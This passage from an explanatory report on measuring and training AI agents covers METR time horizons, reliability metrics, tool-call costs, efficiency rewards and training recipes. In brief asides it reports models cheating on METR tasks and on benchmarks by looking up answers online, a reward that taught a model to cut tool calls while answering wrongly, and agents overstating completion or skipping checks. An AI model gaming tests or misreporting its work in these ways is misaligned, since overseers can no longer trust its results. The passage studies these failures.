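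METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR states that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

The standard method also depends on detecting cheating. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. Any cheating they miss counts as success and lengthens the horizon. The wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different figure for the same model.

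### Consistency over repeated attempts

Researchers measure consistency over repeated attempts with two similarly named metrics. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

For an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, with independent attempts, the two measures over eight attempts are:

pass@8 = 1 − 0.1^8 ≈ 99.999999 per cent

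pass^8 = 0.9^8 ≈ 43 per cent

Pass@k is the right measure when somebody can easily recognise a good attempt and discard the bad ones, as when a programmer asks for eight drafts of a function and runs tests on each. It doesn't suit a task like deleting branches, because seven correct deletions don't make up for an eighth that destroys a colleague's work.

The pass^k measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25 per cent. Those scores are now out of date, but Zhu and Cai still cite the benchmark to show how much less reliable an agent can look when it has to succeed every time.

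The 43 per cent figure holds only if every task is equally hard for the agent. If the agent always succeeded on nine tasks out of ten and always failed on the tenth, its average and its pass^8 would both be 90 per cent. For any mix of tasks with the same average, pass^8 is between 43 and 90 per cent.

METR's results for GPT-5 show that pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, depends on how failures are spread across tasks as well as on the average success rate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its average would be 50 per cent and its pass^8 about 33 per cent. If it instead had a 50 per cent chance on every task, its average would be the same but its pass^8 would be only 0.4 per cent.

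A user would much prefer the first agent, since they could learn which jobs to give it, but telling the two apart takes many runs. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of completing a task has a 53 per cent chance of completing it in all six of METR's usual runs, so six successes are weak evidence that the agent will always succeed.

### Reliability as more than one number

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on safety engineering to divide reliability into four dimensions, which it measures in twelve ways. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with small changes in conditions, such as a programmer writing "remove stale branches" instead of "clean up old branches". Predictability is whether people can tell when it is likely to fail, for example from its stated confidence. Safety concerns how serious the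 failures are.

The paper treats these properties separately from accuracy because an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. An agent that deletes the wrong branches every Monday is consistent but inaccurate. An agent that fails one time in five but reliably says when it is unsure may be easier to supervise than one that fails one time in ten without warning. In the rule for when to ask a person, predictability helps the supervisor estimate q, the chance of harm, and safety helps them estimate L, the loss.

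The study tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. It dates from early 2026, before models such as Claude Mythos Preview, and the two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. Even so, an organisation can't assume that a model with a higher score needs less supervision.

### Full completion and partial credit

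Some benchmarks give an agent credit for completing part of a task, which can change how agents rank. Suppose each task has five parts and one agent always completes four of them. It scores 80 per cent with partial credit, but zero if only finished tasks count. Another agent that completes half of the tasks and does nothing on the rest scores 50 per cent by either method.

OSWorld is a benchmark for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Zhu and Cai report that in the original study the best agent completed less than 12.2 per cent of the tasks, against 72.4 per cent for people. On the benchmark's successor, OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6 per cent of tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent with partial credit. Because the scoring methods differ as well as the models, it is unclear how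 much of the gap is due to each. The 72.6 per cent also can't be compared with the human result, which comes from the original benchmark.

Partial credit is useful to developers because it shows progress on tasks that no agent can yet finish. The value of partial work to a user depends on whether they can see what is missing. A report with four of its five sections written is nearly done, and the gap is easy to see. But if an agent moves four of five customer accounts to a new system and says it has finished, someone has to find out that the fifth was not moved.

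### Rankings by users

Benchmark designers usually choose the tasks and decide what counts as success. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) left both to users. A user set up a virtual computer and wrote a task for it. Two agents, whose names the user couldn't see, then attempted the task on identical machines. The user watched recordings of both, judged whether each had succeeded and chose the better one. The researchers ranked 12 agents using the 2,201 votes that remained after filtering, from a platform with 1,058 users.

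Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked highest, though they succeeded on only about 52 per cent of their tasks. On two web-browsing benchmarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ranked below both OpenAI's Operator and ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5, but the users ranked it above them. But of the five agents that the researchers compared across benchmarks, the ones that users ranked best and worst were also the best and worst on OSWorld.

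CoAct-1, an agent that can write code and call other programs as well as click, shows a larger gap between benchmark and arena results. Its reported success rate on a revised version of OSWorld was 60.1 per cent, the best at the time. In the arena, users judged 41.8 per cent of its attempts correct and it came fifth, although with only 110 votes. It did well on technical jobs such as debugging, but on everyday tasks it often used code where clicking would have worked better. Some of its errors didn't appear on the screen, so users couldn't see what had gone wrong.

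The rankings differ partly because users write different tasks. Their requests averaged about 17 words and often left out details such as a file's location. UI-TARS-1.5 did better on tasks that resembled OSWorld's than on those that didn't. The researchers see this as a sign that agents become too specialised in benchmark tasks, though an agent might simply be better at some kinds of work than others.

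Users judged the process as well as the result. Success mattered most, but some users preferred an agent that failed after making sensible progress or correcting its mistakes. When both agents succeeded, users showed no consistent preference for the faster one. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won most often, while those that asked none or many won less often. This doesn't prove that asking caused the better ratings, because the researchers did not control how many questions each agent asked, and an agent that asks four may already be struggling with the task.

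Wang and colleagues name three kinds of failure that they consider hard to find with scripted tests:

- Agents lost track of information or intermediate goals in long or repetitive jobs, such as converting many files.
- They guessed when a request left something out, and the wrong guess led to further errors. Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator were better at asking.
- They understood the task but made small mistakes in carrying it out, such as scrolling wrongly or adding new text after the old text instead of replacing it.

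The first failure resembles the loss of early instructions when a harness summarises the context, and a clarifying question could prevent the second. The third requires a person to look closely at the result. The agents in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are weak evidence about current models. About three quarters of the users were paid participants judging work on a temporary computer, and had little to lose if an agent damaged something.

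### What benchmarks leave out

The difference between tests and real work is greatest when the goal is unclear. METR needs tasks that a program can score, but in ordinary jobs people may disagree about whether the work is finished, or change their minds about what they want. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

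METR's November update includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI abilities, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have improved to a level METR describes as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

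Data from inside AI companies suggests that the gap between benchmark results and real work is large. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents reach an 80 per cent success rate on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. He calculates that the task length predicted from general capability scores, nearly nine hours, is 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure, but METR did not measure that length. Part of the gap also comes from how METR defines a task's length, because an expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster than the people METR times.

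Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He points to differences between its tasks and real work that METR itself acknowledges: the tasks involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom penalize mistakes. These are good reasons not to treat a model's time horizon as the number of working hours a company can hand over to it. The measurement still has some value, since METR found similar rates of improvement in other fields, though from very different starting points.

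Most benchmarks also let an agent work from start to finish without interruption. A programmer might stop it halfway, change the request, or return the next day after colleagues have edited the same files. The agent would then have to work out which of its earlier steps still made sense. A high score on uninterrupted tasks gives little information about how well it would do this.

Zhu and Cai find that much of the evidence on how agents recover from errors comes from test environments that researchers can reset. Mistakes there have no lasting consequences, so an agent that deletes everything and starts over may do well, but the same behavior could cause serious damage on a company's server.

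Tests can also miss side effects. If a scoring program checks only that the old branches are gone, it will pass an agent that deleted a colleague's branch along with them. Comparing the agent's commands with a reference solution doesn't solve this, because a command may look correct even though nobody authorised it, as Zhu and Cai note. To catch side effects, the designers have to decide in advance what the agent should leave alone and check that it did.

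## Experiments on efficient tool use

Two agents can both tidy a repository correctly, one in 25 steps and the other in 50. A test of the result alone gives them the same score, but the longer run can cost three times as much because the cost of a run grows faster than its number of steps.

### Why each call costs more than it seems

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that may be a short word or part of a longer one. The model remembers nothing between steps, so the harness sends it the whole context again each time. If the context starts at B tokens and each step adds k more, the total input over n steps is

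nB + kn(n − 1) / 2

With B at 20,000 and k at 2,000, a 50-step run processes 3.45 million tokens and a 25-step run processes 1.1 million. Dropping one step from the longer run saves 118,000 tokens, although that step adds only 2,000 to the context. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-PO* that one unhelpful result adds cost and delay to every later step.

Caching makes the rereading cheaper. The company running the model stores the model's computation for the beginning of the context and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. Only 118,000 of the 3.45 million tokens in the 50-step run are new, so caching would cut the input bill by 87 per cent if rereading cost a tenth of the full price. Measured savings are smaller. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on long agent tasks and found that caching lowered costs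 by 41 to 80 per cent and shortened the wait for the first token of a reply by 13 to 31 per cent. Even with caching, input makes up most of the cost of coding agents, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026).

Caching does not shorten the context, which still holds 118,000 tokens at the fiftieth step. Sinha and colleagues found that long contexts make models less accurate.

Agents may make many unnecessary tool calls. Ye and colleagues used a language model to judge 221 runs by two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. The judge classified 68 per cent of all calls as removable, meaning the agent could have left them out or merged them with a neighbouring call and still had the evidence for its answer. This figure probably overstates how many calls a better agent could avoid, because some calls, such as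 searches that find nothing, can be recognised as unnecessary only afterwards.

### Tool descriptions

The context starts out large partly because it describes every tool the agent could use. Many developers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic launched in 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives an example in which descriptions of 58 tools from five services take up about 55,000 tokens before the user asks for anything.

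Anthropic's remedy is to leave most tool descriptions out of the context and give the model a search tool to look up the few it needs. In a setup with more than 50 tools, this reduced the starting context by 89 per cent, from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. The reduction over a whole run is smaller because tool results accumulate either way. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, total input over 50 steps falls by about 54 per cent, from 6.3 million tokens to 2.9 million.

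Accuracy also rose in internal tests that Anthropic, which sells these models, ran with large collections of tools. It went from 49 to 74 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent for the newer Opus 4.5. Anthropic expects less benefit when an agent has fewer than ten tools or uses all of them in every session.

Another way to save the space is to do without MCP. In *Code execution with MCP*, a comment on another Anthropic post, Willison (2025) writes that he no longer uses the protocol with coding agents because he finds ordinary command-line programs more effective.

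The wording of a tool's description matters as well as its length. The most common failures Anthropic saw were choosing the wrong tool and filling in its settings incorrectly, especially when two tools had similar names, such as one that notifies a user and one that notifies a channel. A formal description can state that a date is required without showing which format to use. In Anthropic's own tests, adding sample calls to the descriptions raised accuracy on complicated settings from 72 to 90 per cent. The samples also take up tokens, so they are not worth adding for a tool with one obvious setting.

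Failed tool calls are common. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared agents across nine benchmarks. On two scientific programming benchmarks, agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call, even when they completed the task. Across the three benchmarks whose traces the researchers examined, runs in which an agent recovered from such an error were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed.

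A clear error message should help an agent recover from a failed call using fewer tokens. An agent told "The date must look like 2026-10-07" can fix the call in one step. If the message is only "invalid request", the agent has to guess, and each wrong guess in a 50-step run uses over 100,000 tokens. Anthropic advises developers to test their tools by giving an agent many realistic tasks and measuring how well it uses them.

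### Calls made from code

Suppose a manager asks which of 20 employees overspent their travel budget. An agent that calls one tool at a time requests each person's expenses separately, which puts more than 2,000 expense items in the context, and the model has to add them up itself. Anthropic instead lets the model write a short program that fetches the expenses, adds them up and returns only the names of those who overspent. The program runs in a sandbox, so the expense items never enter the context.

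Anthropic reports that this reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37 per cent, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 46.5 to 51.2 per cent on GAIA, and from 25.6 to 28.5 per cent on a test of finding internal information. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives a larger reduction, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but this is a worked example, with no set of tasks or accuracy figure.

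AIMultiple's *Code execution with MCP*, an outside test from an industry research site, also found large savings. Input fell from 771,000 tokens to 165,000, while output rose by a factor of 2.2 because the model had to write the programs. Output usually costs more per token, but if it costs eight times as much as input, the total bill still falls by about 70 per cent. However, the test may be weak evidence about the benefit of keeping results out of the context. The conventional agent loaded about 15,400 tokens of tool descriptions each time, against about 3,300 for the agent that wrote code, and this difference accounts for nearly all of the saving. Caching would shrink the saving, since tool descriptions don't change and are therefore easy to cache.

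Code also changes what the model and its supervisor can see. A program that deletes every branch older than 90 days will delete one named "keep-for-monday-demo", which a model reading the list might have noticed. Anthropic therefore advises against this method when the model needs to reason about the intermediate results. A person who approves the program approves forty deletions at once and has to understand a loop rather than a single command. Anthropic adds that running code written by an agent requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which all take work to set up.

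### Parallel calls and shorter contexts

An agent can also request several calls in one step. If it makes 50 calls five at a time, it takes ten steps that each add 10,000 tokens, and total input falls from 3.45 million tokens to 650,000. This assumes that no call depends on the result of another in the same batch. For example, an agent can read the histories of forty branches at once, but it has to read them before deciding which to delete.

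The harness can also shorten the context during the run. If it replaces the first 25 steps with a 5,000-token summary, the 50-step run processes about 2.4 million tokens, including the step that writes the summary. That is about 30 per cent less than before.

Summaries can lose information that the agent needs later. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested SLIM, a method that regularly summarises the run so far. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, SLIM raised accuracy from 12.6 to 13.4 per cent on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take persistent web searching, but lowered it from 20.5 to 14.5 per cent on 200 difficult exam questions that require a search. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with SLIM on both sets of questions. The researchers were comparing SLIM with their own method, so they had less reason to make SLIM perform well.

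Storing material outside the context avoids some of this loss. Anthropic suggests that agents write intermediate results to files, which they can reopen when they need the details. This preserves the full record, but the agent still has to know that the file exists and what is in it.

### Budgets for calls

A developer can simply limit the number of tool calls, but according to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), a small fixed limit risks cutting off valid work on problems that require many steps.

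Liu and colleagues studied what happens when an agent knows its limit on tool use. After each tool result, their Budget Tracker adds a note to the context stating how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. The next table shows their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp. The last column gives the cost per question divided by the success rate.

| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
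|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents | 50 cents |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents | 76 cents |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents | 79 cents |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents | 53 cents |

With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did as well as it had with a limit of 100 and no tracker, and cost 31 per cent less. At the same limit, however, the agent with the tracker made more searches, visited more pages and cost more per question than the agent without one. The tracker seems to help mainly by keeping the agent from giving up early. Without it, the agent made only about 14 searches on average when it was allowed 100.

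Most of the researchers work at Google, which sells Gemini, although the tracker also helped Claude Sonnet 4. The gains are modest. With a limit of 100, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent, and each figure varied by about 1.2 points between runs.

When Ye and colleagues stated a tool-call budget in the prompt of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, its success rate on GAIA fell from 40.2 to 35.4 per cent and it made slightly more calls. Repeated reminders may work better than a single instruction, or a small model may be unable to plan around a budget even with reminders.

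### Rewards for fewer calls

Researchers have also tried to train models to use tools efficiently through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. If the reward depends only on a correct answer, extra tool calls don't reduce it.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, therefore made the reward depend on the number of calls. Their method, OTC-PO, gives a wrong answer nothing. In the version called OTC-GRPO, the model attempts each question several times. If the shortest correct attempt used n calls, a correct attempt with m calls earns

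sin(fπ / 2n), where f = 2mn / (m + n)

The reward is 1 when m equals n, 0.87 when the attempt used twice as many calls as necessary, and 0.71 when it used three times as many. If some attempt succeeded without any calls, n is zero and the formula becomes cos(mπ / (2m + c)), where c is the maximum number of calls allowed. When c is 4, the reward is 0.87 for one call and 0.5 for four. A second version, OTC-PPO, processes one attempt at a time and always uses the cosine formula.

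Both versions multiply the reward for correctness by the reward for efficiency. When Wang and colleagues added the two instead, the model learned to collect reward by making fewer tool calls, even when its answers were wrong.

CARE-PO, the method that Ye and colleagues developed, measures efficiency against a fixed budget instead of the model's own shortest attempt. Before training, a language model reduces a successful run on each task to its essential steps, which set the budget, and lists the evidence those steps should uncover. The cost of an attempt is then

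u = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + share of the evidence not found

A correct answer earns more than 1 if u is below 1, and less than 1 if u is above 1. An attempt that makes no calls finds no evidence, so it has the same u as one that uses its whole budget and finds everything. After training, the user can choose low or high effort with a tag in the prompt.

| Training | Model | Test | Calls per question | Accuracy |
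|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTC-PPO | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Natural Questions | 3.28 → 1.04 | 44.9% → 44.6% |
| OTC-PPO | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Natural Questions | 1.74 → 1.01 | 40.3% → 35.5% |
| OTC-GRPO | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Natural Questions | 1.43 → 1.01 | 40.4% → 44.4% |
| CARE-PO, low effort | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | GAIA | 10.66 → 5.20 | 51.3% → 57.4% |
| CARE-PO, low effort | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | GAIA | 8.26 → 3.42 | 40.2% → 39.8% |

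The OTC rows compare models trained with and without the efficiency reward. The CARE-PO rows compare a trained model with an untrained one, so some of the gain in accuracy could come from the extra training. More than half of the calls that the 9-billion-parameter model saved came from runs that had previously reached the 20-call limit, and nearly all of those runs had ended in a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues prefer to judge agents by "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. OTC-PPO raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on this measure by 51 per cent, even though the model answered fewer questions correctly. An agent that halves its calls can lose almost half of its correct answers and still score higher, which most users would not consider an improvement.

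The OTC reward can also train a model to stop using tools almost entirely. When Ye and colleagues applied it to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the average number of calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after 300 training steps. This is partly because a lucky guess sets n to zero in the formula, after which every call on that question reduces the reward. Under CARE-PO, calls stayed well above zero at all three model sizes.

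But CARE-PO worked less well on easier questions, where there was less to cut. On four other benchmarks, made up mostly of questions that take two lookups, the 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy at both effort settings. On one, its accuracy at low effort fell from 75.8 to 63.2 per cent.

Other 2026 papers report fewer calls and higher accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026), which adjusts the pressure to make fewer calls according to a problem's difficulty, cut calls by 44 per cent on a mathematics competition and raised accuracy by 6.6 points, or two questions out of 30. The paper also reports that the OTC reward reduced accuracy, but it allowed every method only one call per problem. Yan (2026), in *Act Wisely*, claims to have reduced calls "by orders of magnitude" in a model that works with images, by having it learn first to solve tasks and then to rely less on tools.

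Nearly all of these experiments test small open models on questions with known answers. An unnecessary search in these tests only wastes money, and if a missing search leads to a wrong answer, the test catches it. When an agent changes files on a company's server, an unnecessary action can do more than waste money, and there may be no test to catch the error caused by a missing one.

### Accuracy against cost

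Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. The average cost of a full run ranged from $13 for the cheapest benchmark to more than $450 for the most expensive.

Higher spending rarely produced the best accuracy, and the most expensive run was among the best-value choices on only one of the nine benchmarks. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30 per cent, while its smaller o4-mini scored 27 per cent for about a fifth of the price. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues use this pair to show the effect of the harness, but the two combinations also used different models, GPT-5 and Claude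 Sonnet 4.

More reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons using the same model, harness and benchmark, a higher reasoning-effort setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract reports a reduction in most runs, but the 21 include ties. For Anthropic's models, the "high" setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the much longer reasoning that later models can do.

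These figures use prices from September 2025 and models that their makers have since replaced. Prices can change quickly. OpenAI's o3 was already 80 per cent cheaper than at its release. Token counts stay useful for longer, and they rank the models differently. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best choices on three of eight benchmarks when judged by token use, but on only one when judged by price. A full budget should also include the supervisor's time and the tokens that any automated reviewer uses.

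### When fewer calls mean skipped checks

An agent can make too few tool calls as well as too many. *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) lists insufficient tool calls among the common faults of models that reason with tools. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) counts knowing when to verify as part of efficient tool use.

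Checking their work seems to help agents succeed. In the traces that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents that explicitly verified their results, for example by writing tests or comparing sources, were 13 to 87 per cent more likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and agents may find it easier to check their work on tasks they can already do.

Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They built an agent that checks each proposed answer against every condition in the question. Removing the checking stage lowered accuracy on BrowseComp from 18.7 to 15.4 per cent, though it made less difference on two smaller benchmarks. The stage also decides whether the agent should continue or try another approach, so the drop doesn't measure the value of checking alone.

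Rewards for fewer calls can discourage this behaviour. In their diagnosis, Ye and colleagues count a call that rechecks an already confirmed result as adding no information. The judge labelled as necessary 21 per cent of the calls that low-effort CARE-PO removed from the 9-billion-parameter model, though the model's overall success rate on GAIA hardly changed.

The value of a check depends on what it could have found, though one that finds nothing wrong will usually look unnecessary afterwards. In the earlier example of an action with a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying 1,000 minutes of work, an extra check that caught half of such mistakes would save half a minute on average. At GPT-5's September 2025 price of $1.25 per million input tokens, one more step in the 50-step run costs about 15 cents without caching, so the check pays for itself if the programmer's time is worth more than about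 $18 an hour.

Call counts can also make a shortcut look efficient. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of working them out. They also found agents that booked a flight with the wrong credit card, which one more call might have prevented.

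## Experiments on training models for many-step work

A chat model has learned mostly from finished text, which contains few complete records of somebody running a command, reading the error message and trying something else. Developers turn it into an agent model by training it to imitate such records and then letting it practise on tasks that a program or another model can score. The Chinese company Moonshot AI described both stages in *Kimi K2* (2025). It generated agent data on a large scale, then used reinforcement learning in real and artificial environments. Other companies have since published their own methods. Most of the evidence comes from these developers, so their measured comparisons deserve more weight than their explanations of why a technique works.

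### Making tasks to practise on

An agent makes many mistakes during training, so it needs an environment where they do no harm. A second language model can simulate that environment. If the agent asks for a list of branches, for example, the second model makes one up. A model can also play the user, like the simulated customers in τ-bench. But *ToolVerse* (2026) warns that environments simulated this way often contradict themselves and keep poor track of lasting changes. A branch that the agent deleted at step 3 might be back in the list at step 10, so the agent can't reliably learn what deletion does.

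The ToolVerse system instead converts descriptions of tools into executable environments. It maps which tools produce data that other tools need, then uses the map to build long tasks. For example, a flight search produces a flight number, a booking needs that number, and an expense claim needs the price from the booking.

*KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, explains how to turn a real project's history into tasks for coding agents. The developers choose a past code change, restore the code to its earlier state, and have a language model write a request that describes the need without revealing the solution. A repair must pass the tests that failed before, which shows that it works, and the tests that already passed, which shows that it broke nothing they cover. Kuaishou made 30,000 verified tasks this way from more than 8,000 repositories.

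Kuaishou also had models rewrite each request in several ways, from detailed specifications to vague everyday wording. This makes the tasks more like the short, incomplete requests that users wrote in Computer Agent Arena, but every version corresponds to the same code change. If the sandbox has no user to ask, the agent earns its reward by guessing what the original programmer wanted, so this training may encourage guessing unless developers also train the agent to ask.

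### The GLM-5 recipe

*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes the training sequence in detail. Before the model practiced using tools, Z.ai trained it on more text about programming, including roughly 10 million reported problems, each paired with a related code change. Z.ai also raised the maximum context in stages from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, which leaves room for long runs.

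The model then learned by imitation. Z.ai built many working environments, collected traces from them and selected the good traces. Even a good trace can contain mistakes, and imitation normally makes a model more likely to repeat everything in an example, including the mistakes. Z.ai left the mistakes in the examples but excluded them from the calculation that adjusts the model. The model could therefore learn to correct a wrong command without learning to issue one.

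Training on examples that show errors followed by recoveries might reduce the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. For its search agent, Kuaishou kept only traces with a correct answer, no failed tool calls and no repeated searches, so the model had no examples of how to recover from a failed call.

Z.ai then used reinforcement learning in three areas:

- Software engineering, with more than 10,000 environments from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. Z.ai used the same two kinds of tests as Kuaishou.
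- Command-line work, with thousands of tasks that language models drafted, built and revised. The software environment built correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.
- Web search, with questions that require evidence from several sources. Z.ai generated them from more than two million web pages and dropped any question that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts.

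For each task, the model makes several attempts. An attempt with reward r produces the training signal

r − r̄

where r̄ is the average reward of all attempts at that task. Actions in above-average attempts become more likely, and actions in below-average attempts become less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. Each success then has a signal of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing.

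Developers therefore need tasks that a model completes some of the time. Kuaishou had the model try each search question eight times and discarded those it always or never answered correctly. The filter also removes some useful questions by chance. A question that the model answers correctly 10 per cent of the time has a 43 per cent chance of eight failures in a row.

Long runs create a further difficulty because Z.ai may update the model several times before a run ends, so different versions produce different parts of it. Z.ai discards runs whose oldest part comes from a version that is too out of date, which probably removes long runs more often than short ones. It also excludes runs that fail because the sandbox crashed, which avoids penalizing the agent for faults it did not cause. However, if the agent's own command caused the crash and the software recorded it as a fault in the environment,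 the agent would avoid a low reward.

Final scores can't show how much each part of such a recipe contributes. Kuaishou's model scored 79.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public code repositories, against 80.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The two finished models differ in many ways, and the benchmark's tasks resemble the ones in Kuaishou's training.

Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports scores before and after one stage of training, reinforcement learning on tasks with images. Scores on text-only tests also rose, from 84.7 to 86.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge and from 56.7 to 58.9 per cent on one that uses long documents. This suggests that training on one kind of task can help with another. But these tests consist of questions that don't require many steps of work, and the comparison doesn't show whether the same amount of extra training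 on text would have helped as much.

### One score for hundreds of actions

In a run of 200 actions, the signal r − r̄ applies to all 200. If an agent succeeds after making 50 pointless calls, training reinforces those calls too. If it deletes the wrong branch at step 190, training also discourages the 189 correct actions before the deletion. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Many attempts can solve the problem in principle, because a useful action appears more often in successful runs than in failed ones, but the number needed can be large. Suppose an agent makes an early check in half of its runs, and the check raises its success rate from 25 to 30 per cent. It takes about 1,270 runs of the task to distinguish this difference from chance at two standard errors. Z.ai used 32 attempts per problem when it trained GLM-5 on reasoning. Training can combine evidence from many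 tasks on which the same check helps, but this is less useful for rare decisions. The amount of practice is already very large. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes while training and evaluating Kimi K3, a successor to K2.5.

Kuaishou addresses this by dividing a run into turns. For each turn, it calculates how much more or less likely the updated model is to produce the same text, and it limits the adjustment if this ratio moves too far from 1. A large change in one turn therefore doesn't affect how training treats the others. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* claims that this assigns credit precisely, speeds up training and improves self-correction in long debugging jobs, but it gives no figures for these benefits where it describes the method. The formula limits how far each turn's probability can move, but it scores each turn based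 on the whole group of runs and has no separate measure of whether that turn helped.

Another remedy gives each token its own score. In the last stage of GLM-5's training, the model makes its own attempts while a version from an earlier stage acts as a teacher. The signal for a token is

ln(p_teacher / p_student)

where p_teacher and p_student are the probabilities that the two models assign to that token. If the teacher assigns 60 per cent and the student 20 per cent, the signal is +1.1, and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher assigns 5 per cent and the student 50 per cent, the signal is −2.3. A wrong deletion at step 190 could therefore have a strongly negative signal while the sound steps before it, on which both models agree, have signals near zero. Z.ai needs only one attempt per problem at this stage.

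This method works only as well as the teacher. The teachers in GLM-5's recipe learned much of their skill from scores for whole attempts, so training them still required dealing with the credit problem. Z.ai uses the method mainly to restore skills that later training had weakened. Kuaishou uses a similar method to merge five specialist models into one, and says the merged model performs slightly worse than the specialists.

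An ablation would properly test either remedy by training the same model with and without it and comparing the results. Kuaishou and Z.ai explain why their methods should help assign credit, but their explanations are weaker evidence than an ablation.

### Training an agent to divide its work

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 as an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among sub-agents working in parallel. Credit is even harder to assign here, because the final answer can be right even if one sub-agent failed, or wrong even if most of them did well. Moonshot therefore trained only the orchestrator. The sub-agents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model, and Moonshot treated their answers as tool results during training.

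The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ1 × r_parallel + λ2 × r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. Moonshot added r_parallel, a reward for starting sub-agents, because an orchestrator can get stuck doing everything itself. It added r_finish to reward subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights on these two rewards, λ1 and λ2, fall to zero during training, so eventually the total reward depends only on r_perf.

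Moonshot also limits "critical steps", a measure of how long the work takes when sub-agents run in parallel. For each stage, it adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage has 31 critical steps. Dividing the same work into 17, 17 and 18 steps reduces this to 19. The measure encourages an even division of labour, but it does not count the total work. Adding two more sub-agents with 18 steps each would leave the count at 19 but add 36 steps to the total.

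*Kimi K2.5* compares the model with and without sub-agents on three tests:

| Test | Single agent | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, difficult web searches | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch, broad collection of information | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

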